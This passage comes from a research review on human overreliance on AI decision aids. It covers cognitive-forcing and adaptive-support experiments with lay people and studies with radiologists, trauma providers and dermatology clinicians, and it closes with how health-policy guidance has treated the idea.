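| Learning policy | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Simple explainable AI | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Explanation only | – | – | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Help chosen at random | – | – | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| AI alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In both experiments, the accuracy policy significantly outperformed simple explainable AI for both groups. It produced complementarity only for high scorers in the smaller experiment and low scorers in the larger one. The Harvard SEAS news item makes the stronger claim that complementarity occurred "in many cases".

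These gains depend on information that no real system would have. The state included whether the AI was right, as a stand-in for how confident the AI was. Since each question had only two options, a system with that information could have recommended the other option whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged that using this information was unrealistic and said they did so to keep other factors from affecting the results. The experiments do show that people decide better when a system hides wrong advice from them. But even when the system had perfect information about the AI's errors, the groups that achieved complementarity beat the AI by only about four percentage points. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which is an imperfect guide, and might lose that margin.

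Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people low in Need for Cognition scored significantly higher on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy (0.66) than after the accuracy policy (0.56), but those given simple explainable AI scored nearly as high (0.64). People high in Need for Cognition learned about the same amount with every policy. In the larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly between the policies for either group.

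One reason the researchers gave was that they knew of only one kind of help that reliably taught people anything, an explanation alone. Another was that the larger experiment had fewer questions with AI help for people to learn from. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) also said that the explanations gave facts about exercises but didn't teach people how to trade off one need against another.

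One result challenges the group's theory that people over-rely on AI because they do not think. If the theory is right, help that makes people think should produce both more learning and less overreliance. In the larger experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone than from simple explainable AI (0.66 against 0.58), but they also over-relied more. Both differences were just significant (p = 0.04), and the difference in learning did not hold up when the researchers compared all six kinds of help at once. In the smaller experiment, overreliance was also higher with explanations alone (0.72) than with a recommendation and explanation (0.63).

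Buçinca and colleagues concluded that some people over-rely on AI after reading an explanation and finding it plausible. The acceptance rates measured in 2021 had not ruled this out. The finding also limits what can be concluded from the 2022 learning study, because its AI never gave a misleading explanation. Making people think about advice helps them catch an error only if something in the advice reveals it.

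### How far adaptation answers the adoption objection

Buçinca and colleagues proposed adaptive support in 2021 partly because users might resist forcing functions. Encouragingly, participants in the later experiments rated the task no less enjoyable and no more demanding with the accuracy policy than with simple explainable AI. In the smaller experiment, high scorers trusted the accuracy policy significantly more than simple explainable AI, and low scorers trusted the learning policy significantly more than simple explainable AI.

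But the accuracy policy avoids the objection mainly by requiring little extra thought about the AI's advice. It usually shows the answer when the AI is right and usually leaves people to work alone when the AI is wrong. The system could use only one of the three forcing designs from 2021, the on-demand button, so these experiments do not show whether people would accept occasionally having to wait for advice or answer first. Sessions in the larger experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants could not switch the system off. Over months of use, people might start to treat missing advice as a warning, or resent losing help on the hardest cases.

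Gathering the data could also meet resistance. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), which develops another method for adapting help, points out that Buçinca's approach needs a purely exploratory phase before it can learn a policy. In a hospital, that would mean choosing more or less at random what help clinicians got, if any, while they treated patients. The system also needs to know how much each worker enjoys thinking. Buçinca and colleagues warned that employers could use this information to discriminate, and argued that workers should decide what the system tracks.

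### Cheaper checking, or evidence instead of answers

Other researchers have explained the group's findings differently. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. They suggest that explanations failed in earlier studies, including the group's food studies, because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

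They tested this with mazes, which let them vary the effort. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some, the AI also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. Among 340 participants, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following the line was far easier than solving the maze. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose.

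On this account, designers can make checking easier instead of forcing people to think, which would also avoid the adoption objection. The payment result suggests that professionals with more at stake might check more carefully than online workers do. But a line through a wall is an unusually obvious mistake. In the exercise experiments, the AI's misleading reasons were short and true, so they were easy to read but did not expose the error. Making checking easier may therefore work best for tasks where a wrong answer looks wrong once someone examines it.

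In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called evaluative AI. The system would show evidence for and against the options a person was considering. Like the 2022 explanation-only design, it would make no recommendation, an approach that researchers have since tried in trauma care. In the exercise task, however, an explanation alone favoured only one option, and Buçinca and colleagues suspected that some participants had read it as a recommendation. Miller's system would make that mistake less likely by presenting both sides.

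Buçinca and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a fact-checking study, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. They also report that people seem to mind evaluative AI less when they can explore the evidence themselves than when they receive a fixed critique of their decision. In their own experiment, however, participants who compared two options still over-relied on the AI when both were poor, so a system that presents both sides must also include the right answer.

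### Designing for the worker

The group now calls its goal "worker-centric AI", meaning systems that help people do their jobs today and also support their competence, autonomy and sense of meaning over time. Buçinca told Harvard SEAS that policies such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-stakes systems on the assumption that a person will catch the AI's errors, but that people may miss them if the interaction is badly designed.

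The emphasis on competence and autonomy comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that also includes the need to feel connected to others. Gajos told Harvard SEAS that "as respectable engineers, we can optimize for human happiness." He argues that computer scientists can model these needs and make them goals of their algorithms.

So far the group has optimised only for accuracy and for scores on later questions. It has measured enjoyment and feelings of competence but not optimised for them. In the contrastive experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, and people who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less. A system optimised to make workers feel capable could therefore differ from one optimised to build their skill.

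## Tests with clinicians and other experts, 2022 to 2026

Nearly all the evidence for cognitive forcing so far comes from lay people making simple decisions with a simulated AI. A radiologist or trauma surgeon can check advice against years of knowledge, often has less time, and is legally liable for the result. Any of these differences could change the effect of a forcing function. Experts might notice wrong advice without one, or might not have time for one. Liability could make them check more carefully, or make them afraid to overrule the AI.

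Gajos and his collaborators reply that experts take mental shortcuts too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a study of trauma care that Gajos co-wrote, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that emergency clinicians often rely on rules of thumb because they make many decisions quickly and with little information. They cite Croskerry on 30 ways such rules fail in emergency medicine, such as looking only for evidence that supports a first diagnosis. But they concede that forcing strategies slow people down, which is a real drawback in an emergency.

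The antidepressant experiment supports part of this reply, because prescribers chose worse drugs when they got wrong advice than when they got none. It did not test whether a forcing step would have helped them.

### Experts who answer before seeing the AI

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the equivalent of the 2021 update design with 19 veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present, with help from an AI model that Mars was considering for deployment. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's estimates.

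| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The overall difference was small (89% against 91%) but statistically significant. The study was too small to establish the differences in accuracy. If those differences are real, answering first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of findings.

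The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI's. Their final answers were less accurate than the AI's (90% against 94%). Gajos and Mamykina had suspected that answering first has a similar effect on lay people, strengthening their trust in their own judgement without making them weigh the AI's.

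Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start seem to have given them more thought. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who answered before seeing the estimates. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on a few people.

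One result supports the idea that experts need less forcing when the stakes are high. When the AI flagged a less urgent finding, 76% of radiologists who saw the flag at once marked the finding as present, compared with 65% of those who answered before seeing it. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more of their own effort into urgent findings, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

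The study also complicates the objection that users dislike extra effort. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Yet those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also seemed less willing to use it in their jobs (3.2 against 4.2), although that difference was not significant. They may have rated the AI lower because they saw little value in advice that came after they had already decided.

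Mastrianni and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ophthalmologists disliked features meant to reduce bias in a decision-support system, because the features added steps such as justifying certain decisions. Their objections don't show whether the extra steps would have improved their decisions.

### Deciding against the clock

A forcing step should be most burdensome under time pressure, which the group first studied with lay people. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through logical rules. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

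In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those who saw the AI's advice at once accepted significantly more bad advice under time pressure than without it. Under time pressure, they also accepted more bad advice than people who answered before seeing the advice, but they worked faster and were about as accurate overall. Swaroop and colleagues concluded that showing advice at once gives people in a hurry a better trade-off between accuracy and time, even though it increases overreliance.

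The result shows why reducing overreliance is not always the right goal, but it may not apply to emergency medicine. Participants needed no prior knowledge because each alien came with a complete set of rules, and they had all the information from the start. Trauma teams, by contrast, are trained to decide quickly and receive information piece by piece.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested that situation in trauma resuscitation, the emergency treatment of a badly injured patient, in this case a child. After consulting physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., they built two displays. One summarised the patient's injuries and vital signs as they were reported and highlighted abnormal values, drawing on Miller's proposal to give people evidence instead of answers. The other added a recommendation at the end on whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

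Thirty-five trauma providers from six hospital systems, most of them surgeons or emergency physicians, each completed 12 vignettes based on real cases. In each vignette, a recorded voice described the patient for about 90 seconds, and participants had to make their decisions no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They had no AI in three vignettes, an AI summary alone in three, and the summary with recommendations in six. The AI was simulated, and nine of its 12 recommendations were correct. The researchers excluded one participant's decisions because of technical problems, leaving 816 decisions to analyze.

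| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | 0.01 |
| Summary alone, against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 0.33 |
| Summary and recommendations, against summary alone | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | 0.15 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the odds of a correct decision were higher with the first kind of support. Only the first comparison was significant, so the experiment shows that the full display helped, but not that the recommendations were the reason. The result for the summary alone is compatible with a substantial benefit or with none.

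### How a late recommendation can act as a forcing function

The AI in this study could make a recommendation only after it had the patient's information, and by then most participants had made up their minds. In about half of all decisions, they chose a first answer before hearing the results of the physical examination. The recommendation then challenged a view they already held, as in the update design, but no one had required them to answer first. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong "because it forces me to stop and think". Participants took no longer to decide with the AI than without it.

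This is an attractive answer to the adoption objection, because the pause comes from the timing of the work and adds no step. But Mastrianni and colleagues did not test it against a recommendation shown at the start, so they could not measure what the timing contributed. Their records of individual decisions also suggest that the recommendations changed few minds:

- In 134 of 408 decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.
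- When a correct recommendation did appear, participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones, but in another 51 cases they had already chosen a wrong answer and still ended with one.
- When a wrong recommendation appeared (71 cases), participants switched to the wrong answer twice and gave it as their first answer six times.

Wrong advice can therefore have caused at most eight errors, whereas 51 errors remained despite correct advice, so these clinicians made more errors through underreliance than through overreliance.

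A further doubt is that some of the benefit may be due to chance. In vignettes with recommendations, final answers chosen before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% or 56% for answers chosen at the same stage in the other vignettes. The recommendation could not have improved these answers, because people had not yet seen it. Seeing it later could have led people to replace some wrong answers, which would raise the accuracy of those left unchanged, but there were too few such changes to explain the whole gap.

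Participants preferred the display with recommendations to having no AI. Eighteen said they had taken the recommendations into account and 12 said they had ignored them, some because the advice lacked nuance or because they did not know how the AI had been trained. A surgeon called it "discomfiting" to receive advice that conflicted with a decision already made.

Several participants also worried that overruling the AI could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. A surgical resident thought that being a junior doctor would make it harder to go against the AI. Liability could therefore push clinicians towards overreliance, a pressure that experiments with online workers leave out. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals state clearly who is responsible when a clinician follows or rejects the AI.

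### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison between clinicians and lay people. The study tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Mamykina, who ran the 2022 learning study with Gajos, is a co-author. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

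Every participant judged 12 photographs of skin and saw the AI's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or text written by a language model.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell melanoma from a harmless mole | Name the disease |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Average gain with AI | 6.1 points | 21.5 points |
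| Effect of wrong advice | Loss of 14.6 to 21.1 points | No significant change |

Lay people gained most from the language model's text when the AI was right (13.4 points) and lost most with it when the AI was wrong (21.1 points). Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians resist wrong advice because they check it against their own knowledge. They also warned that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

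That warning matters here because the physicians named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without help, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one would have overrelied on the AI without any change in score.

To deal with the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential". They counted people as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. This measure does not distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on any image would get two images wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) even while ignoring the AI. Students know less than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than physicians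 did.

Other evidence suggests that expertise does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. Besides the study of antidepressant prescribers, Mastrianni and colleagues cite one in which radiologists struggled to tell whether an AI's predictions were correct and made poor decisions when those predictions were wrong.

The dermatology study also tested the effect of order by showing half the participants the AI's advice before they answered and the other half after. Order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either population. But among physicians who saw the language model's text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based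 on user expertise*, also reports that making users give a hypothesis first might help.

Random assignment should balance knowledge between the two orders, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between students and physicians. But small groups weaken the evidence. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Among lay people, deference increased by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences.

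### Guidance, trials and routine use

Researchers have cited cognitive forcing often and tested versions of it with clinicians a few times. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI linked to their patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's article *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). But none of the studies in this section describes a hospital where clinicians must take a forcing step before they see or accept AI advice. Mars came closest, since it was considering both of the designs that Fogliato and colleagues tested.

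Cognitive forcing has also had little visible influence on health policy. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief on AI in diagnosis written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes automation bias and warns that clinicians may lose skills they hand over to AI. The brief does not represent the agency's official position. The guidance for hospitals and clinicians on the AHRQ website recommends training, monitoring for errors and asking how accurate a tool is, but not forcing steps. The reference list on the site includes Croskerry and research on automation bias, but nothing by Gajos or Buçinca.

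ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, takes a similar approach. AHA lists 14 recommendations from ECRI's 2026 report, and none is for clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer. ECRI recommends training in critical thinking and cognitive biases, which is closer to Croskerry's original idea than to the version Buçinca and colleagues tested. It also wants clinicians to document how AI affected a diagnosis. This might prompt some reflection, but ECRI presents it as a governance measure.

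Biro and Salvador tell clinicians to ask for information about a tool's accuracy. This information helps clinicians judge how far to trust the tool's advice, for example by showing that it is less accurate for certain patients, whereas a forced step makes them do something, such as answer first or wait. Clinicians can ignore information more easily than a step they have to complete.

It may also be difficult to get clinicians to ask about accuracy. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about what a trauma display should include, only three wanted information about how well the model performed. The others may have wanted it at another time, since a resuscitation leaves little time to read statistics.

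Outside medicine, Gajos's group has taken its ideas to humanitarian negotiators, who bargain for access to people in conflict zones. "ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do" (2025) describes this work. According to Harvard, the group's prototype draws diagrams that help negotiators find possible areas of agreement and assess risks, and leaves the decisions to them. More than 100 professionals from organisations including the United Nations and Médecins Sans Frontières have attended workshops where the group shared its findings. Their attendance shows professional interest but not that they use the tool in negotiations, and the group says only that such tools could "potentially" reduce overreliance.

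Harvard SEAS reported Buçinca's warning that the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act may not catch errors. Biro and Salvador make a similar point about medicine in their AHRQ brief, noting that people do not always review AI output well. Both warnings concern people who accept wrong output, but the radiologists and trauma providers more often kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Requiring a human reviewer would not by itself reveal either failure. A regulator would also need to know how often reviewers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.
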